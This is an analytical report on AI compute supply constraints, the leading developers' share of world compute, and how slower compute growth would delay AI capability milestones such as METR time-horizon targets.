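| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
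| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From the first row to the last, investment rises 10,000-fold and the wait grows by four to five years, so each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year. Applying this rule moved the projected date of OpenAI's trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

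The delay reaches five years because the extra waits for successive expansions add up. At 2.2-fold growth a year, OpenAI needs about 5.3 annual expansions to go from $15 billion to $1 trillion, which is 1.8 tenfold increases. If the extra wait rises steadily from zero to 1.8 years, it averages 0.9 years per expansion, for a total of about 4.8 years (5.3 × 0.9).

This calculation assumes that the company waits for each expansion to open before it orders the next. Epoch AI assumes this because, it argues, investors want to see what one round of spending earns before they pay for a larger one. If orders overlap, the longer wait delays the trillion-dollar cluster only once, by 1.8 years, to around 2032. Large buyers now order far ahead. Nvidia, for example, had promised suppliers $390 billion by October 2026, of which it expects to spend $203 billion in fiscal 2028 and more in later years. The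 assumption that companies wait therefore seems too pessimistic while money is plentiful, though it could become realistic if investors grew cautious.

Epoch AI's main estimate is that lead times lengthen by a year for each tenfold increase, but it allows that they may lengthen by only four months "instead of 8 months". Under the same calculation, the cluster would arrive around 2032 if the figure is four months and around 2033 if it is eight.

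xAI's Colossus, built in 122 days, is the best-known exception to the table. But xAI put it in an existing warehouse, and other developers have struggled to build as quickly. The cloud company Nebius and its builder planned to finish the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey site in four months. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that it took ten or eleven, which they still consider very fast.

Colossus shows that the lead times in the table can be too long, but the delay to 2035 depends on how much lead times increase with size. Epoch AI's later data on gigawatt-scale sites allow a rough check of that increase. These sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). The first 100,000 H100s at Colossus needed about 170 megawatts, so a gigawatt site is roughly six times larger. The fastest gigawatt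 site took about nine months longer than that first phase of Colossus, or nearly a year for each tenfold increase in size. This is consistent with the model's assumption, but a comparison of two record-setting projects is weak evidence.

Estimates of how long a data center takes to build also depend on the starting point. Epoch AI measures from the first visible construction work, while Knuhtsen and colleagues say that more than four years can pass between buying land and opening a data center. Large companies shorten the wait by securing land and permits for several sites in advance.

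Growth at the largest sites has not slowed so far. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *Largest AI Data Center* projects that no site will be meaningfully larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and that the record will return to its trend by early 2028. Such a pause would not confirm the lead-time model, which predicts a lasting slowdown.

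OpenAI's own growth will be a better test because the model describes a developer's total compute. If gigawatts are a fair substitute for dollars, growing 2.2-fold a year would take the company from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to about 9 in 2027. The lead-time model implies between 6 and 7, and OpenAI plans to have more than 10.

### What money can speed up

| Way to get more supply | Approximate wait |
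|---|---|
| Outbid phone makers for logic wafers | 4 months from wafer to finished chip |
| Order new packaging tools | Up to 8 months for delivery |
| Upgrade a chip factory with new lithography machines | 2 years |
| Expand a factory that makes electrical equipment | 2–3 years |
| Order large electrical equipment from several leading makers | 3–4 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |
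| Get a grid connection in some crowded cities | 7–10 years |

Money can change who gets the existing supply almost immediately, but it takes longer to increase the total supply. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that buyers of on-site power systems now commonly pay 10% to 15% in advance to hold a place in line. This helps those buyers but makes others wait longer. Outbidding phone makers for wafers, by contrast, raises total AI compute because it moves supply into AI from another industry.

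Developers can also avoid the slowest steps. Many are installing gas turbines or fuel cells on site instead of waiting for a grid connection. Some buy electrical equipment from Chinese manufacturers or use prefabricated buildings that need fewer workers. These methods have limits too. Morgan Stanley estimates, according to Scenari Economici, that the American workforce can install only 10 to 20 gigawatts of gas generation a year, so a developer may have turbines but no one to install them.

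Forecasters looking one year ahead can ignore factories and power lines that nobody has started to build. Over two or three years, companies can add packaging lines, upgrade chip factories and finish most data centers. Beyond five years, there is time to expand almost everything in the table except the slowest grid connections, so a forecaster who expects a shortage to last that long should explain why companies won't build enough.

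### How shortages draw investment

Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion, then $390 billion, in successive quarters of 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the latest increase was mainly for several years of memory supply. Nvidia is also paying for other companies' factories. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* describes agreements worth nearly $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor and billions more for its rival SPIL. Epoch AI notes that major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix, including the lithography machines.

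Manufacturers have responded with larger expansion plans. By July, TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had originally estimated. But so many orders at once have lengthened the wait for equipment from between three and six months to as many as eight. Even when capacity grows, the relief can be temporary. TSMC increased its packaging capacity almost fivefold in two years, and demand caught up again within months.

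A forecast of a shortage can help to prevent it. If Morgan Stanley's warning leads developers to order more turbines and train more electricians, the final gap may be much smaller than 38 gigawatts. The original forecast would not have been wrong, because it was conditional on the measures expected at the time. A forecaster who uses such an estimate should check which responses it already includes and adjust only for the others.

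Shortages can also discourage investment in other inputs. SemiAnalysis argues that TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines if it won't have the logic wafers to use them. TSMC also sends staff to check how quickly American data centers are being built and whether they will have electricity, according to ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США*. If power looks scarce, TSMC may build fewer chip factories. Suppliers who plan this way tend to match their capacity to one another's, so solving one shortage may raise output only slightly before another limits it.

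Memory makers face the greatest risk of building too much, because their new plants will open only between 2028 and 2030. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) lists overcapacity among the dangers of the current boom. A power shortage could cause overcapacity sooner. Morgan Stanley warns that customers with nowhere to install their chips may postpone or cancel orders, and that suppliers of memory and optical parts would be among the hardest hit. The memory shortage could then end well before 2030 without any increase in compute in use.

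## Does a limit on world supply also limit the leading developers?

A limit on world supply may not limit the leading developers for several years, because a few developers can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and the two leading developers use 20 of them. Without a shortage, the world total would triple to 300 in a year and the leaders' compute would quadruple to 80, leaving 220 for everyone else. If a memory shortage holds the world total to 250, the leaders can still reach 80 by outbidding other buyers, who then get 170. A forecaster who cut the leaders' compute in proportion to the world total would expect 67, a sixth too low.

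### How much compute do the leaders use?

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half. Likely users of the rest include smaller AI companies, people running freely downloadable models, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

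Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had disclosed and assuming that its new chips each year matched the mix that Nvidia was selling. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million in total, but data centers need time to install them. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running at the end of 2025 and OpenAI had 11% of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were running and OpenAI had 14%.

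In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) added ranges for all five developers. The figures still describe December 2025.

| Developer | Median, millions of H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
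| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

The medians add up to 38% of 16 million. Dividing by 12 million instead would give 51%, but a longer installation time also means that fewer of Google's and Meta's own chips were running. Allowing for that brings the share to about 47%, so "less than half" is still true, but only narrowly.

The estimates vary widely in quality. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates OpenAI's compute from power and gets nearly the same result from its cloud spending. The Anthropic figure rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. For DeepMind, Epoch AI started with the 3.4 million H100-equivalents that Google probably had in operation. Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind's work and models used 35% of that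 half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. The Meta estimate depends on a similar guess about how much compute its advertising and content systems use.

Estimates of a developer's compute also depend on the definition of "use". Cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their own data centers. Epoch AI counts this compute for Anthropic, which pays for it, but not for OpenAI, which doesn't. The choice could change either company's estimate by 10% to 25%.

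### How quickly can their share grow?

If both growth rates stay constant, the leaders' share after t years is

starting share × (leaders' growth ÷ world growth)ᵗ

In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world total, slightly above the 18% in the table. Their compute grows fourfold a year while the world total triples, so their share rises by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. The next table starts from the same 20% and varies the growth rates.

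| Leaders' growth per year | World growth per year | Time for share to double | Share after three years | Share after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 years | 47% | 84% |
| 3.4-fold | 2.6-fold | 2.6 years | 45% | 76% |
| 4-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.6 years | 73% | Impossible (over 100%) |
| 3-fold | 2.6-fold | 4.8 years | 31% | 41% |
| 3-fold | 2-fold | 1.7 years | 68% | Impossible (over 100%) |
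| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | Never | 12% | 8% |

A limit on world supply can leave the leading developers' growth unchanged at first but shorten how long it can last. If they keep quadrupling their compute, a fall in world growth from 3-fold to 2.6-fold cuts the time until they would need every chip in the world from 5.6 years to 3.7.

The second row fits the latest evidence best. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists findings from November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and that world compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If compute grows in line with spending, the two companies' combined compute grows 3.4-fold a year. This assumption is rough because better chips provide more compute per dollar, while scarcity in 2026 has raised rental prices.

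Part of the apparently faster growth in 2025 may be an artifact of a change in method. Epoch AI's estimates of Anthropic's compute rise 5.7-fold during the year, from 209,000 H100-equivalents to 1.19 million, but the first estimate is based on spending and the second on power. Anthropic's reported cloud spending rose only 2.7-fold between 2024 and 2025.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel instead forecasts the two companies' share of new compute. He expects them to take about 30% of what the world adds in 2026 and 40% to 50% in 2027. If total compute grows 2.6-fold in a year, 62% of the compute at the end of that year is new. Starting from 18%, the two companies would have about 25% of all compute at the end of 2026 and 38% at the end of 2027, if their new chips are typical of what others buy. To pass half by the end of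 2028, they would need about 58% of that year's additions.

Patel's 30% may be a little high. The two companies began 2026 with a combined 3 to 4 gigawatts, and Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts that year. If the two companies took 30% of that, they would finish the year with more than 6 gigawatts each, but Patel says only that both will be above 5.

### What could stop them?

The formula assumes that other users will give up chips. Many have long-term contracts, including Meta, which has reserved $14.2 billion of capacity from CoreWeave through 2031. The leaders can sometimes pay such users for their capacity. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The deal moved existing capacity, equal to about 2% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, from one leading developer to another.

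A developer can also lose compute gained this way quickly. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's share prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic's deals with SpaceXAI are now worth up to $120.5 billion, and that either company can cancel with 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. Most of Anthropic's other large contracts are much harder to leave.

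Some chips may never come onto the market because their owners want to use them. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute and Meta about a tenth. Chinese companies own just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. About 68% of the world total remains after excluding the Chinese and Meta chips, the half of Google's chips that its cloud business doesn't use, and the part of the cloud half that runs Google's own models. OpenAI and Anthropic could together reach that share only if every other cloud customer got no compute, so they could not reach 80% unless Google or Meta sold far more of theirs.

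So far, owners of compute have been willing to sell it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply Anthropic with compute while competing with it, and that Google's contract alone is worth at least $114.5 billion. Price may become the larger obstacle. Patel says compute usually costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, presumably per year, and that almost anyone can make a profit at that price by running a freely available Chinese model. To take 70% or more of new compute in 2028, the two leaders might have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt.

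The leading developers can pay more for chips than others because they earn more from each one. Those earnings depend on being allowed to sell their best models. Patel cites OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-6 Astra as an example of how safety rules could reduce what the leaders can bid. That delay was short, since Epoch AI had published test results for the model by mid-September.

Export controls keep Chinese companies from bidding freely for American chips, which leaves more for OpenAI and Anthropic. But American developers are unlikely to rent chips made and installed in China. Patel thinks China could add 50 gigawatts in 2029, equivalent to about 20 gigawatts of American chips if most of the chips are Chinese-made. With 90 to 100 gigawatts of additions expected worldwide that year, perhaps a fifth of new compute would be unavailable to the leading developers. China is still far from that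 scale. In November, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

Money is a weaker constraint for now. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a buildout that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom and Google promised to cover part of the lenders' losses on most of that debt. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without that protection, but they required 8.5% interest instead of 5.75% and will be repaid last if the deal fails.

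Anthropic's larger bills are still to come. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the company's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the compute is delivered. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a pace of $67 billion a year. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* reports that revenue growth had slowed. If sales level off, Anthropic will struggle to pay for the compute it has already ordered and will have little reason to bid for more.

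### When there is no more share to take

Once the leading developers' share of world compute stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. When that happens depends on the highest share they can reach. If their share was 18% at the end of 2025, and their compute grows 3.4-fold a year while the world's grows 2.6-fold, they would reach 40% in late 2028, 50% in the second half of 2029 and 68% in late 2030. For each year, a forecaster can use whichever is lower, the leaders' own trend or their maximum share multiplied by world supply.

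To keep quadrupling after that, the leaders would need the whole industry to quadruple too. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending on chips and data centers would have to roughly triple annually (4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1). If spending starts at $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed $9 trillion in 2029, or about 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

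Growth in total compute would slow rather than stop. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and installed 67 of them in the past year. If spending then stays flat while chips provide 30% more compute per dollar each year, buyers add 87 units in the first year and 113 in the second. Ignoring chips that wear out, total compute grows by 87% and then by 60%.

### Training, experiments and serving users

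The size of a training run also depends on how the developer divides its own chips:

compute for one run = world compute × developer's share × share of its compute used for the run

OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Research had a larger share in 2024, and most of that share went to experiments rather than final training runs. Patel says a leading developer typically uses 50% of its compute for experiments, 10% to develop the final model and 40% to serve users. If OpenAI has 11% of world compute and uses a tenth of it for final training, its final training takes about 1% of the world total. Patel says the first and largest stage of training Anthropic's Mythos model drew less than 200 megawatts for about two months, at a time when the company had several gigawatts.

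Anthropic's share prospectus shows more clearly how such a split can change. Tom's Hardware used it to estimate where the company's spending on compute and infrastructure went.

| Use | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3-fold |
| Free users (at most) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4-fold |
| Training, experiments and internal use (at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9-fold |
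| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8-fold |

Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the total in 2026, down from 44%. That is far below the 60% to 80% for inference that Epoch AI found in earlier disclosures, so forecasters shouldn't apply the older range to Anthropic. However, the new figures measure dollars instead of chips, and they count employees' use of Claude with research. Anthropic also says it had less compute than its customers wanted, so a shortage may have reduced its spending on them.

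Research compute at Anthropic thus grew faster than the company's total, but this can't continue for long. Research and internal use already take two-thirds of the company's compute, so their share could grow only another 1.5-fold even if Anthropic stopped serving customers. Final training runs have more room to grow because they can also take compute from experiments.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 10 for its largest training run. Its total compute used to quadruple each year but now only doubles, to 200 units and then 400. The largest run can still quadruple each year, to 40 units and then 160, if its share of the total rises from 10% to 20% and then 40%. In the third year it would need 640 of 800 units, or 80%, which is more than the 60% that Patel's split assigns to all research and training. The largest run would therefore grow at its usual rate for two years,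 and then its growth would have to slow sharply.

Developers may not want to go that far, because they find better training methods through experiments. The capacity of the largest site, which has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, would also limit any run that has to fit in one data center.

Patel nevertheless expects developers to move compute from serving users to training. Patel says Anthropic has earned as much as $50 for every $10 it spends on serving customers. At that rate, serving customers with a fifth of its compute could bring in enough to pay for all of it, before salaries and other costs. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that shareholders would accept the shift. If a developer with 20 gigawatts could earn $100 billion a year from each gigawatt, moving another tenth of its compute to training would reduce its annual revenue by $200 billion.

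## How much does slower compute growth delay capability?

A developer whose compute grows more slowly will probably improve its models more slowly too. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive that if growth in research compute halves, growth in capability also halves. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks and estimates the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

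### From compute to time horizon

In this theory, a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency doubles when better methods let a developer get the same result from half as many operations. If every tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor, then

horizon growth = γ × (training compute growth + efficiency growth)

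where γ is roughly the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises 1%. Growth here is logarithmic, so a fall from fourfold to twofold a year counts as a halving, because compute then doubles once a year instead of twice.

Efficiency comes from research. Developers test ideas by training many smaller models, which takes experimental compute. Ideas tend to become harder to find as a field advances, so a fixed number of experiments a year yields smaller and smaller percentage gains. Efficiency can keep growing at a steady rate only if experimental compute grows too. Whitfill and colleagues take an equation for this from the economics of innovation. In the long run, it gives

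efficiency growth = r × experimental compute growth

where r measures how much extra experiments help. When compute growth changes, efficiency growth gets halfway to its new rate within months.

If a developer splits its research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, both grow as fast as the total. Combining the two equations gives

horizon growth = γ × (1 + r) × research compute growth

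Since γ and r are constants, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite a value of about 0.95 for r at OpenAI. With these values, a tenfold increase in research compute makes the horizon 7.7 times as long. Larger training runs contribute a factor of 2.8 and better algorithms a factor of 2.7.

The derivation relies on the fact that OpenAI's research compute and its models' horizons both grew at roughly constant rates between 2018 and 2025. These trends alone can't show that compute growth caused horizon growth, especially since the industry's staff and investment were also growing quickly. The causal claim comes from the assumption that experiments drive algorithmic progress.

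### A test on two model families

Whitfill and colleagues tested the link between training compute and horizon on two families of freely downloadable models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer used nearly the same methods for every model in its family, so efficiency stays fixed while training compute varies. They measured Llama's horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's from scores on other benchmarks.

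If the theory is right, the points for each family should form a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and the lines should have the same slope. A single slope fitted to all 30 points explained 90.6% of the variation within families, across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute.

The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so the larger ones had less data per parameter. Developers of the models METR tracks have probably kept that ratio closer to constant. The researchers therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the amount a well-balanced training run would have needed for the same result, which raised R² to 0.949.

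A curve that flattens as compute grows fits even better, with an R² of 0.972, although a more flexible curve usually fits at least slightly better. If the flattening is real, each further gain in capability takes more compute, so a slowdown in compute growth delays capability more. In the researchers' projection, the delay to one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

The test shows that more training compute lengthens the horizon when methods stay the same, but it doesn't show the other half of the theory, that experimental compute determines how fast methods improve. The same data imply that algorithmic efficiency has grown about 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly 2-fold to 37-fold, is too wide to determine how much of past progress came from algorithms.

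### The delay rule

Suppose progress falls to a fraction k of its old speed at date t. A milestone that the old trend would have reached at date T was then T − t years away. At the slower speed it takes (T − t) ÷ k years, so it slips by

(T − t) × (1/k − 1)

If growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 slips by one year to 2030, and one due in 2031 slips by three years to 2034. Later milestones slip more because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower speed.

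A forecaster finds k by dividing the logarithm of the new growth factor by the logarithm of the old one. The table assumes compute had been growing fourfold a year.

| New growth in compute per year | k | Slip if due 1 year after the slowdown | Slip if due 3 years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.79 | 0.3 years | 0.8 years |
| 2.6-fold | 0.69 | 0.5 years | 1.4 years |
| 2-fold | 0.50 | 1 year | 3 years |
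| 1.5-fold | 0.29 | 2.4 years | 7.3 years |
| 1.25-fold | 0.16 | 5.2 years | 15.6 years |

A mild slowdown in compute growth delays capability by months, while a near-halt can delay it by a decade or more. The last row uses the growth rate that Europe 2031 forecasts for 2031, so whether compute then grows 1.25-fold or 2-fold matters far more than whether it grows 2.6-fold or 3-fold.

The rule applies only if the slowdown is permanent. If it lasts d years and the old growth rate then returns, every later milestone arrives d × (1 − k) years late. A two-year shortage that halves growth therefore delays those milestones by one year. If suppliers overbuild and compute catches up with its old trend, the delay shrinks.

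The date t should be when the developer's own compute growth slows, which can be years after the world's supply becomes tight. Suppose the two leading developers' compute grows 3.4-fold a year until they hold half the world's supply in mid-2029, and then grows 2.6-fold a year, in line with the world total. Then k is 0.78, and a milestone due in mid-2031 slips by about seven months. A forecaster who dated the slowdown from the start of 2027, because chips were already scarce, would expect a slip of 15 months.

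### What the projections assume

Whitfill and colleagues applied their relationship to OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending through 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that operations per dollar would keep improving at the 2018–2025 rate and that compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030. On these assumptions, OpenAI's compute growth stays close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows.

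With slower compute growth, the projection has AI reaching one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The tasks an AI can complete 80% of the time are shorter than those it can complete 50% of the time, so it reaches the 80% milestone later, and the slowdown delays that milestone more.

These delays imply a severe slowdown in compute growth. If growth slows at the start of 2028 and the one-month milestone was due in late 2029, k must be about 0.3 for the milestone to slip four years. OpenAI's compute would then grow only about 1.5-fold a year, and much of that growth would come from better chips rather than higher spending. OpenAI has since changed its spending plans several times, but a larger total wouldn't by itself remove the delay, because the rule depends on how fast compute grows after 2028 and the extra spending could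 come before then.

The starting point has changed more. Globaia reports that METR's measured horizon had reached roughly 17 hours by April 2026, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. A month of full-time work is about 170 hours, so a one-month horizon is a little over three doublings away. AI would reach it in early 2028 if the horizon doubled every seven months, as it used to, or in spring 2027 if it doubled every four months, which is close to the recent trend.

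A slowdown that begins in 2028 would therefore delay one-month tasks by a few months at most, and 2033 is no longer a sensible central forecast for them. With a k of about 0.3, it would still delay tasks that take a person a year by almost five years on the seven-month trend and by a little over one year on the four-month trend. The faster AI progresses before the slowdown, the less the slowdown can delay any given milestone.

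### Does research labor matter?

Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of their main equation. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without extra compute. The assumption is reasonable if a laboratory has more ideas than it can test, because another researcher then adds little. It fails if better researchers can get more from the same experiments.

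In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add staff to their model. They give labor about two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic research and compute one-third, and cite growth of 1.6-fold a year in OpenAI's workforce. If compute has been growing fourfold a year, staff account for about 14% of horizon growth, and halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 43%. They give a rounded figure of 45%. Including human researchers therefore barely changes the result, partly because developers can't hire them nearly as fast as they can buy chips.

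AI systems that do research could offset much more of the slowdown. In the same equation, effective research labor would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to fully offset a halving of compute growth. No company can hire at that rate, but the number of copies of an AI model could grow that quickly for a while. If effective labor grew threefold a year, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about a quarter instead of nearly a half.

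Three things limit how far labor can make up for scarce compute. The equation assumes that labor can always replace experiments, but a team that has to train a model to test an idea will sometimes have to wait for chips. AI researchers also run on chips, so a shortage restricts both labor and experiments. Finally, a July 2026 report by Trammell, listed on Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, finds that even millions of virtual researchers may be held back by the difficulty of dividing and recombining their work.

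Opinions differ widely on whether AI research could sustain itself without more compute. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that for this to happen, the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than current data suggest. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind interviewed by Gladstone AI expect full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, within 3 to 12 months. If they are right, the Whitfill model could stop applying before the slowdown it describes begins.

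A developer can also protect its largest training runs by giving experiments a smaller share of its compute, but this works only briefly. Suppose it has 10 units of compute for the final training run and 50 for experiments, and both had been quadrupling every year. Now its total research compute only doubles each year. If the final run still quadruples to 40 units, experiments rise to 80, and the horizon grows at 68% of its old rate instead of 50%. Quadrupling the run again in the second year leaves experiments at 80, and horizon growth falls to 51% of its old rate. In the third year, another quadrupling would take more than all the research compute available.

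### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a more complex forecast that includes compute, human labor and the automation of research. Its main milestone is an "automated coder", an AI that can replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. The forecasters extend METR's horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute this would take, then simulate how quickly a company would reach that level. In the simulation, progress slows when compute or staff grows more slowly and accelerates when AI speeds up research.

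The model replaced one that the same group had built for AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025. With typical settings, the new version moved the arrival of a similar milestone from January 2027 to December 2031. The forecasters attribute the five-year change to four revisions:

| Revision | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speedup from AI research before full automation of coding | 2 years |
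| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Counting experimental compute as an input to software progress | 1 year |
| New estimates for other settings, mostly for the horizon trend | 1 year |

Compute thus accounts for up to two of the five years, and one of those two comes from correcting the model rather than from expecting fewer chips. Whitfill and colleagues found a longer delay of four years for one-month tasks, but the two studies assume different slowdowns and measure different milestones, so the difference between their results doesn't show how much labor matters.

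The shape of the horizon trend mattered more than either compute revision. Under one forecaster's settings, an automated coder arrives in 2029 if each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. With a steady exponential trend, the date moves to 2034, or to 2030 if the horizon doubles every four months.

Compute becomes important again once AI can do most of the coding. In the model, faster coding helps less and less as a shortage of chips holds up experiments, and further progress depends mainly on research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In 38% of simulations, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. With median settings, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. A forecaster who accepts these figures should give substantial weight to the possibility that the proportional rule fails, but shouldn't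 assume that it does.

### What the evidence from 2026 shows

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) most clearly challenges strict proportionality. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures of capability and compared how well they predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, including METR's time horizon. The best fit was a separate trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. These models brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

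Over the same period, growth in the total computing power of AI chips sold slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold. If horizon growth depended on compute alone, it should have slowed too, unless the leading developers' own compute grew much faster than the market's.

The acceleration may still have come from compute that developers moved to a new use. Around 2024, they began to use far more compute for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. One of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model argues that developers could increase this amount very quickly only because it started from a low base. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of their training compute, it can grow no faster than the total, and progress should return toward its older pace. On this view, the recent trend is a poor baseline for the delay rule because it would have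 slowed even with unlimited chips.

The acceleration is also fairly narrow. The three measures that show it focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed none, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

Google DeepMind's experience with its Gemini 4 Argon model fits the compute explanation better. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration of AI research. According to the Russian article on the report, Google's internal index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. This 30% increase in the rate was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment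 and compute.

Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that in late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account, crediting recursive self-improvement for faster development and better performance. The two statements may partly reflect different models, since Google had released several more by then. The October report is the better evidence because it gives measurements, though its conclusion also rests on a survey of only 12 senior staff.

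METR found a much larger change at Anthropic. Its November report estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. If so, that contribution accounts for more than a quarter of current progress, because the increase makes up about half of current progress and AI caused more than half of the increase.

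A forecaster can allow for this by splitting progress into two parts. If a share s would continue unchanged through a compute slowdown, overall progress falls to

s + (1 − s) × k

of its old speed. With s at 0.25 and k at 0.5, progress falls to 62.5% of its old speed, and a milestone due three years after the slowdown slips by 1.8 years instead of three. This is generous, because AI researchers need chips and their contribution would probably suffer in a shortage. Anthropic's spending on research and internal use had also grown nearly fivefold in a year, so it is hard to separate what AI labor added from what extra compute added.

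The falling cost of AI is another indicator of software progress. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a science exam for about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for 1/725 of the cost.

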